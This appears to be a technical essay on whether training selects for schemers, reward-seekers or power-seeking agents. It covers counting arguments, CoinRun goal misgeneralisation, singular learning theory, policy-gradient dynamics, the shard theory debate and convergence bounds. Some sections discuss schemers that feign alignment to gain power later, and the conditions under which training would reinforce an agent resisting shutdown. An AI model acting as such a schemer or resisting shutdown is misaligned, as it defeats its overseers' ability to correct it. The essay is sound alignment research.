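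A reader objected that human-friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The essay's author replied that this is another counting argument, this time about spaces of goals, and drew an analogy with biology. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs without great difficulty. The analogy shows that something rare in a space need not be rare among the results of a selection process. It gives no reason to think that training favours friendliness the way life on land favours legs. The author also accepts that a count is still some evidence.

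### What the CoinRun agent learned

The CoinRun experiment gives some idea of which minima real networks end up in. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the game. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, a trained agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

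When the coin was placed at random, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently. They call this combination of intact skill and the wrong goal *goal misgeneralisation*, a term borrowed from another group. The reward function was correct, because it rewarded the agent only for collecting coins.

An agent that ignores the coin may still pick it up, because the coin often lies in its path. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference could easily arise because the standard agent is better at avoiding lava and monsters.

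Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was heading for. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through it and kept going. Their training method also builds a critic, which estimates future reward, and the critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. So a single training run with a reward for coins produced a policy that goes right and a critic that associates reward with the wall.

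On the all-minima version, training in these levels selected for reaching the right-hand end but did not select between coins and walls. But Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several random seeds, so the outcome was not an arbitrary draw from the policies that fit. In a maze experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, so colour and shape predicted the reward equally well. They then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They conclude that goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on inductive biases, and expect networks to learn proxies over the intended goal when the proxies use simpler features or bring reward more often.

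When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. If an agent that only runs right picks up 59% of the misplaced coins by accident, as in the rerun, it misses only about 0.8% of the available reward in such training, but even that small loss is enough to remove it from the set of minima.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper by a different group, describes a variation in which the loss can't explain the result. Coins appeared only in the rightmost 20% of each training level, but the trained agent pursued coins anywhere. A policy that sought coins only in that region would have had the same training loss, as would many stranger policies, but training produced the policy a person would find most natural.

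### Counting schemers

Carlsmith's report on scheming contains a well-known "most minima" argument. Suppose developers reward a system for the gold coins it collects within an episode. A system that does as intended must value those coins, one with a misgeneralised goal must value something that tracks them very closely, and one that seeks reward must value reward in that episode. A schemer can value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these might give it a reason to score well now and gain power later. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

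Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it. It assigns equal probability to every high-scoring model, even though schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that may affect which one SGD finds. Similarly, a man who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith also notes that most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but that this doesn't make cars hard to build.

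He adds an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the other goals' numerical disadvantage, and a large training run may have more than a million.

The argument depends mostly on the halving assumption. If a schemer and a non-schemer score equally well on every training task, differences in reward can't steer training towards the non-schemer. Carlsmith thinks schemers are probably at a disadvantage, because they have to work out why cooperation serves their long-term goal and watch for chances to defect. But if this extra reasoning lowers a schemer's score and the network could have done without it, the schemer is not at a loss minimum. The argument for hope then depends on a difference in loss, and the count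 no longer matters much.

Carlsmith is moved by a "hazy" counting argument, which he describes as unprincipled and informal. He reasons that there seem to be many ways to end up with a high-scoring schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid it. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system of somewhat more than human ability that understands its situation and has gone through standard training on long, varied tasks. That estimate draws on many considerations besides the counting argument.

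### The same argument predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. A network that generalises has to give the right answers on new data, while one that overfits can give any answers there, as long as it gets the training examples right. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so by the parody's logic we should expect training to select one.

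Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. It generalised to new problems, although almost none of the functions that fit its training data do. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 training problems right. Belrose and Pope say the proportion of these with more than 50% accuracy on the other problems is too small for standard software to compute. A rough calculation with logarithms puts it at about one in 10^185,000,000.

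Networks can represent functions that fit the training set but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained classifiers to do well on the training set and badly on other data. These "poisoned" networks had near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training in the same experiment reached 98.5% test accuracy. The poisoned solutions were usually close to the good one in parameter space, so not all minima generalise, even near where ordinary training ends up.

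Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. They also object to counting goals, because people who do so picture a system with a slot for its goal and separate machinery that pursues whatever the slot contains. They think that networks instead learn habits tied to particular contexts, and that people attribute goals to them afterwards. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

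Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments himself, agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said that his arguments count parameter settings. The difference is large because simpler functions tend to have more settings. Suppose a network's parameters take up N bits of memory and a solution requires particular values for s of them. The other N − s bits can take any values, so 2^(N−s) settings compute that solution. A solution that fixes ten fewer bits has 1,024 times as many settings. Steven Byrnes argued in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting and simplicity are therefore two ways of describing the same thing, and that neither predicts overfitting.

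Carlsmith replied that a failed guess in one case need not discredit the same kind of guess in another. If a man goes golfing in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, we still have little reason to think that he avoids Chinese restaurants. For good generalisation to be evidence against scheming, we would need some property that generalising networks share with non-schemers and that schemers lack. Consistency between training and new data isn't enough without further detail, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

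The parody defeats the count of functions, and I see no way to rescue that count.

It doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%, though, because not knowing what training favours is no more reason to be confident that it avoids schemers than that it produces them. Confidence that it avoids them would require positive evidence about inductive biases. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

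Another participant asked what counting solutions adds once we weight them. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong. Others replied that one can always count the solutions and then multiply by the weights. That is true, but the forecast then depends on the weights, and the most developed theory of them comes from Bayesian statistics.

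### Volume and the learning coefficient

Bayesian learning starts with a prior, a probability density φ(θ) over parameter settings. After n examples it multiplies the density at each setting by e^(−nL(θ)), where L is the average loss per example, and rescales the result so that the total is 1. Settings that fit badly lose nearly all their weight. The weight of a whole region U, before rescaling, is

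Z(U) = ∫_U e^(−nL(θ)) φ(θ) dθ

A region U can have a large Z(U) because its best setting fits very well or because it contains a large volume of settings that fit nearly as well as its best one. The *free energy* of the region is −log Z(U), so lower free energy means higher probability.

*Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives an approximation for large n:

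free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the region's best setting, and λ is the *local learning coefficient*, which describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as we demand a better fit. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so it shrinks more slowly when λ is low.

In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d parameters, λ = d/2. Neural networks are usually *singular*, meaning some parameter changes leave their outputs unchanged. Their minima then form curves or surfaces with a lower λ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the loss a²b² on the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1. This loss is zero along both axes. At ε = 10^(−6), the settings within ε of the minimum cover about 0.8% of the square. For the bowl a² + b², they cover about 0.00008%, roughly 10,000 times less, although both losses have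 two parameters and the same minimum value.

If two regions have equal loss, they differ only in the λ log n term, ignoring the smaller terms in the approximation. At n = one million, log n is about 13.8, so a gap of 10 in λ makes a difference of about 138 nats (units of natural logarithm), or odds of about 10^60 to one in favour of the region with lower λ.

Differences of this size outweigh most counts. Carlsmith's invented ratio of 2^100 to one is about 69 nats, so a difference of 5 in λ would cancel it. The ratio of 99 to one in Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown result is only 4.6 nats, and a difference of one third in λ would reduce that to zero or double it, depending on the direction. Nobody can tell the direction from the theory alone, because it depends on how a particular network represents the two kinds of goal and on the data.

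A solution that is not a loss minimum can also have the lowest free energy. Suppose a simple solution has a λ lower by 10 than a complex one, but its loss is 0.001 nats higher per example. The simple solution has lower free energy until n reaches about 117,000, where 0.001n overtakes 10 log n. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this possibility to argue that a correct training signal may not be enough. If the developers intended the complex solution and the simple one is a misaligned approximation, a Bayesian learner can prefer the approximation even though it fits the data worse. With enough data, the difference in loss outweighs the difference in λ unless the losses are almost exactly equal.

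### When the formula describes gradient training

Watanabe's result is a theorem about Bayesian learning from a large number of independent examples. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) sets out its technical conditions, which include that the prior meets mild requirements and that the log ratio between the true probabilities and the model's is analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Many networks use a unit called ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so the theorem doesn't cover them as it stands.

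Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty because the policy influences which data it receives. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free-energy approach to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. This makes the theory relevant to the systems in the power-seeking theorems, but it still describes Bayesian learning.

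Applying the Bayesian analysis to SGD assumes that training ends in each region about as often as the Bayesian weights imply. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the settings SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

Bayesian updating and gradient training can differ on the waiting game's second starting state, which training never used. The data don't change the prior probabilities for that state, and gradient updates don't change its own parameter. If each run starts from a fresh draw from the prior, the two methods agree on average over many runs. But if every run starts from the same pretrained network, every run ends with that network's chance of waiting in that state, while a broad prior would still spread its weight over many values.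 For the methods to agree, the prior therefore has to resemble the distribution of starting points, which is hard to satisfy when developers fine-tune one network.

Theory gives some reason to expect noisy training to move in the Bayesian direction. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies a method that adds random noise to small gradient steps. Among settings with the lowest loss, the noise pulls the network from less singular regions towards more singular ones, and the pull becomes extremely strong close to the more singular regions. The noise in ordinary SGD comes from sampling the data and has a different structure, so the result doesn't necessarily apply there.

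*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the formula to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. Among solutions with comparable loss, the one with lower λ gains Bayesian weight as n increases, and the paper derives exact expressions for λ in small networks with quadratic units. But grokking typically happens while the network trains for longer on a fixed set of examples, so explaining its timing requires the assumption that extra training steps act like extra data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explicitly present a similar assumption as a hypothesis.

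Researchers can also estimate λ in networks trained with SGD by sampling settings near the trained one. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that they have done this in large networks, and that changes in λ during training correspond to qualitative changes in behaviour. *Patterning* (2026) combines λ with measures of how a network responds to changes in its data, to try to choose data that lead to a desired internal structure. λ is therefore useful for describing a network's development, but its correlation with behaviour doesn't establish that SGD finds solutions in proportion to their volume. Experiments can test that claim more directly by comparing optimisers with random sampling of minima.

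*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) needs a weaker assumption. It takes a network at some point in its training and treats nearby parameter settings as a small Bayesian model, with a prior that keeps samples close to that point. This allows one to study a trained network's structure without assuming that training samples from the whole parameter space. Because the method covers only the neighbourhood of that point, it doesn't explain why training reached that neighbourhood instead of another.

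## The local-gradient reading

Training can reach a solution only by changing its current parameters. Each update depends on those parameters and on a batch of data, which in reinforcement learning is usually generated by the current policy. A better network that training has not reached has no effect on the update. People who favour the local-gradient reading therefore think that anyone who says training selects for a trait should be able to describe a path that begins at the parameters developers would actually start from and along which the updates increase the trait.

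Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* fits this reading because it describes reward as acting on the computations an agent has actually used.

### The update for one sampled action

Suppose an agent is in state s and takes action a with probability π(a|s). Let Q(a) be the average return it gets if it takes a and then follows its current policy. Its expected return from s is the sum of π(a|s)Q(a) over all the actions. To find the slope for the choice made in this state, we hold Q fixed and differentiate the probabilities. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the slope is

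Σ π(a|s) Q(a) ∇log π(a|s)

This is an average over the actions the policy takes, so training can estimate it by letting the agent act once and using the term for that action. Subtracting the agent's average return from every Q(a) leaves the slope unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and the sum of π∇log π is therefore zero. Q(a) minus that average is the advantage A(s,a), and the update for a single sampled action is

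Δθ = η A(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)

In practice, training has to estimate the advantage too. If the policy is a softmax with a separate score for each action, the update changes the scores as follows:

sampled action a: + η A(s,a) (1 − π(a|s))

any other action b: − η A(s,a) π(b|s)

Suppose the agent has three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the step size is 1. If it samples the first action, and that action has an advantage of 1, the three scores change by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. If the advantage were 0.1, each change would be a tenth as large. An action that earns 100 when the policy averages 100 has an advantage of zero and produces no change, so a large reward doesn't by itself mean strong reinforcement.

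If the sampled action has a negative advantage, the signs reverse and the other two actions become more likely, although the agent tried neither. How much each score rises depends only on how likely that action already was, so the update contains no information about which is better. An action with a probability of one in a million gains about a millionth of a point. Training therefore doesn't directly reinforce behaviour that the agent never samples, but it can change that behaviour indirectly, through parameters shared with behaviour the agent does sample.

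Turner gives the example of a StarCraft glitch that would give AlphaStar a million points for a sequence of 300 precise actions. If the agent takes each correct action with 90% probability, it completes the sequence about twice in 10^14 attempts. At 99% per action, it succeeds about once in 20 attempts. Neither success rate depends on the size of the reward, which affects training only after the agent has received it.

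Turner suspected that the agent might never find the glitch, however long it trains, because training on ordinary strategies could make the necessary actions rarer so quickly that the chance of ever finding it stays below one. He said he hadn't checked the mathematics, but a simple model supports his suspicion. Under small softmax updates, the probability of an action that usually loses reward falls roughly as 1/t after t updates. The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so the agent will eventually take such an action again. If the glitch needs two such actions in the same episode, the probability falls roughly as 1/t², and the sum over an endless run is finite. If that sum is small when the glitch first becomes available, the agent will probably never find it.

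### What decides between equally good solutions

Even when many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, there is a reason training finds one rather than another, as a regression with two weights shows. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example, both features and the target equal 1, so every setting with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly.

If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 1. The two slopes are always equal, so each update changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Starting from (0.8, 0), the weights have to gain 0.2 in total, so each gains 0.1 and small steps lead to (0.9, 0.1). Starting from (0, 0.8), small steps lead to (0.1, 0.9).

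Both models have zero training loss, as do infinitely many others. But on a test input with only the first feature, the first model predicts 0.9 and the second 0.1. Someone who knows the starting weights can calculate these predictions in advance, without deciding how to count or weight the line of minima.

A forecaster who doesn't know the exact starting weights may still know how developers choose them. Suppose each weight starts at an independent random value with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Across runs, the test prediction then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. In nearly every run, the trained model relies on the two features about equally, although the solution (0.9, 0.1) has the same loss.

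The way the network computes its weights also matters. Suppose each weight is the square of an adjustable parameter, so that w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂². Small-step descent now preserves the ratio of the weights instead of their difference. From (0.8, 0), it reaches (1, 0), and the test prediction is 1 instead of 0.9. The data and initial predictions are the same, and the new model can still represent both solutions, so the result differs only because descent takes a different path.

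### The argument over "SGD selects for X"

Turner applied this kind of reasoning to alignment in a late 2022 online discussion of *shard theory*, a research programme that he and Quintin Pope had started. It models an agent as a collection of "shards", influences on its decisions that form through past reinforcement and activate in particular contexts. For example, a baby that has enjoyed juice might acquire a shard that makes it reach for the bottle.

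Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher, thought that sophisticated systems might still pursue reward. A system trained on a narrow set of tasks can do well by pursuing something that merely accompanies reward. As the range of tasks grows, fewer such substitutes remain perfectly correlated with reward, and training should select against the rest. Steven Byrnes suggested that developers could keep a young system away from opportunities to tamper with its reward until it understood the danger and chose to avoid them. Chan answered that if we select agents hard enough for doing well at X, we should expect them to care about something like X, though he did not claim it would be exactly X. He considered reward hacking quite likely by default but far from inevitable.

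Turner objected that he didn't know what selecting "hard enough" meant, and argued that explaining it requires discussing how training works. He also pointed out that the feedback from training fits many criteria at once. For example, selection for human approval is equally selection for human approval until next year, followed by extremely high approval in situations that involve making cheese. Dismissing the second criterion as more complicated relies on a claim about which solutions the training method favours, which goes beyond the bare fact of selection.

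Turner's best-known example is a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows little biology. The gunsmith reasons that a wolf with a sniper rifle would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, and concludes that wolves will evolve rifles if they have enough time. The claim about fitness is true, but no series of available mutations leads from a wolf to a wolf with a rifle. Turner thought that in many arguments about AI, people likewise drew very strong conclusions from the premise that training selects for reward. In his view, they considered little about how strong the selection was, how it worked, how long training lasted, how large the network was, or the net direction of the various pressures.

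Turner's wolf example shows that a path can be missing, but not that there is no path to a system that seeks reward. Half a rifle is useless to a wolf, but a rough idea of what the graders want may already help a language model score better, and a more accurate idea may help further. Gradient descent also calculates a slope for every parameter at each step instead of relying on random mutations. Turner's example is therefore a reason to look for useful intermediate stages, and Chan's hypothesis may have them.

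Turner accepted that people could repair selection arguments, but said that they rarely did and that they would have to discuss mechanisms to do so. Someone in the thread suggested that we don't need to know the mechanism if we can observe variation in the trait. People could breed tamer dogs without knowing any genetics because some animals were already tamer than others. But the variation has to be visible to whatever does the selecting. Someone hiring a dogsitter can't observe how candidates will behave alone in the house, but can reject one who steals during the interview. This helps if people who steal in front of the owner also tend to steal when the owner is away.

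In reinforcement learning, updates can act only on variation in what the policy does during training. Another participant granted that SGD can't detect how an agent will generalise beyond the training data, but argued that trained networks generalise well in practice: image classifiers work on new pictures, and agents that play Atari games still do fairly well from new starting positions. On this view, a trained agent might keep maximising something very close to its reward function in new situations. The participant added that agents certainly maximise reward on the training data, because SGD selects for it. Turner rejected this last claim, citing the StarCraft glitch as part of his answer. Christiano had made a similar claim about episodes that appear in training. Limiting the claim to those episodes helps him only if the network has also sampled the best behaviour in them.

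The two sides disagreed less about reward itself than the argument suggests. Turner thought there was only about a 2–5% chance that agents would base their decisions primarily on something tightly correlated with reward. But he thought there was about a 60% chance that they would care about reward for its own sake to some extent, and so choose more of it if all else were equal. He thought people care about reward in this weaker sense too.

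A related exchange concerned whether diverse training environments are enough for the gradient to lead to an agent that pursues reward directly. If the environments vary enough, any narrow drive will at some point lead the agent away from reward. Turner's opponent argued that the gradient will then be nonzero, so training can stop only at an agent that pursues reward directly. Turner answered that such an agent can exist without the gradient leading to it. He is right, since a nonzero gradient may add an exception to the narrow drive instead of replacing it, and training may also stall where the agent never samples the better behaviour. But the diversity argument still gives us some reason to expect that a narrow drive won't survive unchanged.

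### From one update to a whole run

A single gradient can be a poor predictor of how a long training run will turn out. In the waiting game, for example, the updates first made waiting rarer and later made it nearly certain.

An answer in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain of thought* applies this objection to more capable networks. It suggests that current networks mostly respond to immediate cues that have accompanied reward, but that smarter networks may form an accurate abstract concept of reward. The author strongly expects such shifts and considers shard theory useful for describing networks only until they occur. After such a shift, updates could strengthen reward-seeking that the earlier network could not express.

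People who favour the local-gradient reading can accept this, because the reading doesn't imply that the first update will resemble the last. They reply that a forecast has to model the training trajectory, including when the new concept appears and in which episodes using it gets more reward than the agent's existing habits do. If the concept develops during pretraining, the shift may come before reinforcement learning begins.

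Turner attempted such a model in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which asks how one might train an AI that cares about diamonds. The AI first learns to predict data and to imitate people, including some who walk towards diamonds because they want them. As a result, it sometimes approaches diamonds even before policy-gradient training begins. Developers then reward it for getting near diamonds, first in simple walks and later after chess games and increasingly hard mazes. Each stage is meant to produce behaviour that the next stage can reinforce.

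The story is specific enough that critics can dispute individual steps. One critic pointed out that the people who label the training data make mistakes, some of which follow simple patterns. A drive that exploits those patterns would earn more reward than a drive towards real diamonds, so the updates would strengthen it more. In a well-known experiment, for example, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that human judges thought it was grasping the ball. Another participant in the discussion agreed that something like this happens, but expected the network to end up with both drives. Deciding between these views would require knowing how often the two drives lead to different actions during training, and how much the updates strengthen each drive when they lead to the same action.

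Forecasters can sometimes model a trajectory without following every update. In the regression, the difference between the weights never changes, so a single subtraction predicts where training will end. No comparably simple rule is available for the goals of a large network, so forecasters have to rely on rougher knowledge, such as what the pretrained model can already do and which behaviours the graders reward.

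A pessimistic argument also uses local gradients. If a capable system already seeks the maximum reward in training to protect its goal, as a schemer would, it behaves the same way whatever the goal is, so there is no gradient towards the goal the developers wanted. A zero gradient leaves the goal where earlier training put it, so the argument doesn't show that the goal will be random, although some people conclude this. It does imply that developers can no longer rely on reward to correct the goal once the system has started to reason this way, so it matters a great deal whether the goal or the reasoning develops first.

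Over many updates, a trait can also become more common even if no update favours it on average. Alek Westover and Khandelwal, writing with a colleague on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that random drift selects for misalignment, because an AI system is more likely to become misaligned the more often people modify it. Suppose each modification shifts some measure of a system's values by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the system counts as aligned while it is within 10 units of its starting point. About 5% of such systems are out of range after 25 modifications, 32% after 100 and 62% after 400. The average shift is always zero, so on the local-gradient reading training doesn't select for misalignment here. Calling the process selection also hides the assumption that nothing pulls the system back. Developers who test each version and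 correct its faults could keep most systems in range.

Developers also select in ways that the gradient doesn't capture. They may train a network several times and keep the version that does best on a separate test. In the 2022 discussion, one participant suggested that stopping a run when a second measure of performance is high amounts to selecting for both measures. Turner disagreed because the stopping rule doesn't contribute to any update. He also thought that choosing among a dozen runs was weak selection. A choice among 12 runs provides at most log₂12, or about 3.6, bits of information. If a trait appears independently in 1% of runs, even a perfect test would find it in any of the 12 only 11% of the time.

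This outer selection can be much stronger over years of research. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* points out that reinforcement learning researchers are themselves trying to build systems that maximise a reward function, within some constraints. If today's algorithm gets stuck, they look for one that doesn't, as they did when they developed Go-Explore for *Montezuma's Revenge*. A missing path is therefore evidence about a particular training method and starting point, and researchers may have removed the obstacle by the time the systems we are worried about exist.

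### When updates would strengthen power-seeking

In the power-seeking theorems, a state's POWER depends on the best use an agent could make of its options, whereas a policy gradient depends on how the current policy uses them. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Increasing the number of lasting options from two to ten raises POWER from 2/3 to 10/11. An agent that picks among the options at random averages 1/2 in both cases, so the extra options do not make its updates favor the state with ten.

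To see when an update would favour keeping options open, consider a coding agent that can ask for extra computing time. Asking costs it 0.1 of reward because it has to wait. If it uses the time well, its expected reward rises by 0.4, and otherwise the time doesn't help. Let r be the probability that it asks and m the probability that it uses the time well. If r is a logistic function of its own parameter, the slope of the return with respect to that parameter is

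r(1 − r)(0.4m − 0.1)

Updates make asking more common only if the agent already asks occasionally, because the slope is zero at r = 0. The agent also has to use the time well in more than a quarter of cases. Below that, the last factor is negative and updates make asking rarer. At r = 1% and m = 20%, the slope is about −0.0002. Raising m to 50% changes it to about +0.001, and also raising r to 50% changes it to 0.025. An optimal agent would ask in all three examples.

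The skill doesn't have to come from episodes in which the agent asked. Developers might give the agent extra computing time in other tasks, where it would learn to use that time, and pretraining on human text might teach it that it can ask and something about what to do afterwards. For ordinary resources such as time, money or access to files, I expect capable systems to meet both conditions fairly often. The conditions are harder to meet for resistance to shutdown. Someone has to threaten to switch the agent off during training, and the agent has to prevent it at least once and then earn more reward than it would have otherwise, within the period over which training counts reward. If someone notices the attempt, the developer can make its advantage negative by penalising it.

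Even when all of this happens, the update directly reinforces only one way of keeping options open in one kind of situation. For training to increase power-seeking in general, the change to the parameters behind the request for computing time must also make the agent more likely to seek other resources. The update might instead strengthen a habit of asking for time whenever the tests run slowly. Researchers could check which happened by comparing successive checkpoints on tasks not used in training, such as one where the agent can acquire permissions it doesn't need.

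## How close training comes to an optimum

An optimal coding agent would ask for extra computing time even if today's agent never does. If training always reached the optimum, the agent's current habits would affect only how long that took, and a forecaster could predict its final behavior by working out the optimal policy. Anyone who relies on the optimal-policy reading therefore needs to know how close real training comes to an optimum, and which objective that optimum is for.

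### Convergence for policies stored in a table

Agarwal and colleagues proved the main positive result, for a finite decision process with rewards between 0 and 1 and a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every action in every state. If training follows exact gradients with a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, and episodes can start in any state, the return from every state converges to the best return available from that state. In the limit of endless training, all three readings then give the same outcome.

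Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether episodes have to start in every state. In the waiting game, exact gradients reached the optimum from a single starting state, so the condition isn't always necessary. But without it, the gradient can be tiny even when the policy is far from optimal. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a long chain of states that has a reward only at the far end. The agent has four actions in each state, and its probability of picking the one that leads towards the reward is less than a quarter. The policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves. For a chain of 602 states, their formula gives a gradient smaller than 10^(−71) in size, although the policy's return is at least 75 short of the best. A flat training curve can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it almost never reaches the reward.

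The convergence theorem gives no rate, but *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) does. After t updates, the shortfall is at most a constant divided by t. The constant grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability that training ever gives to an optimal action, so a lowest probability of one in a million multiplies the bound by 10^12.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that convergence really can be this slow. Their assumptions favour training, with exact gradients, episodes that start in every state equally often, and an initial policy that picks actions uniformly. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. For any discount rate between 0.96 and 1, any step size η below (1 − γ)²/5 and any number of states |S| above a constant times (1 − γ)^(−6), they construct a process in which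 training needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates before the average shortfall across states drops to 0.07. The process has at most three actions per state. Li and colleagues don't give values for the constants c₁ and c₂, so the formula describes how the time grows and can't predict the length of any particular run.

The process contains a chain of key states, and each takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes a million updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 10^9, 10^13.5 and 10^20. The early slump in the waiting game is a mild version of this problem. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a review, also attributes the slowness to optimal actions whose probability is close to zero.

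Li and colleagues designed their process to be hard, and a different update rule may avoid the difficulty. The *natural policy gradient* changes each action's score in proportion to its advantage, without multiplying by the action's probability or by how often the agent visits the state. Agarwal and colleagues showed that it comes within ε of the best return after on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. In the waiting game, starting from p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the probability of waiting would drop only to about 32% under this rule, compared with 1.8% under the ordinary gradient.

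Li and colleagues describe the natural gradient as the basis of PPO, so their lower bound doesn't carry over directly to the methods that many developers use. But the natural gradient is fast when it has exact advantages, and a real run has to estimate an action's advantage by sampling that action.

Agarwal and colleagues also obtained a guarantee for ordinary gradients by penalising very small probabilities. For ten states, two actions and a discount rate of 0.9, their formula requires more than 10^13 updates to guarantee a return within 1% of the largest possible. Real training may be far faster, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect that. These proofs apply only to policies stored in a table.

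### When all the likely answers score about the same

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on training speed that covers neural networks. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a *reward model* learns to predict human preferences and a language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They assume exact gradients, very small steps and rewards between −1 and 1. The language model can be any differentiable network that writes its answer one token at a time.

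For a given prompt, the *reward variance* measures how widely the scores differ among the answers the current model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts. The factor in front depends on the size of the increase, the strength of any penalty for changing the model, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the parameters affect the network's outputs. If the other quantities stay the same, a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long.

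Training can take much longer than this minimum. Suppose a model chooses between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0, and picks the better one with probability one in a million. The variance is about 10^(−6), so the variance term in the bound is 100. With a single logistic parameter, exact gradients and a step size of 1, training takes about a million updates to raise the better answer's probability to 50%.

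A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the language model writes a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them correctly, but the reward variance is only 0.000025, compared with 0.25 if the scores were 1 and 0. Developers usually rescale the scores, but that won't fix the low variance if the scores differ most between answers that the language model hardly ever writes.

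For policies stored in a table, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve the true reward than one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. In their experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, training on a proxy could even increase the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. The same reward model can also produce high reward variance for one language model and low variance for another. How close a run of fixed length gets to the optimum therefore depends on the initial model as well as the reward.

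### The optimum under a penalty

So far, "optimal" has meant the highest expected reward. Developers of language models often maximise something else:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a *reference policy*, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y sampled from the current policy π. β controls how strongly the objective penalizes departure from the reference.

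To find the best policy for a single prompt, we differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each answer, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the result to zero gives

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0

and therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the reference policy plays the part of a prior and the reward that of evidence. On this objective, even a perfect optimiser keeps part of its starting point.

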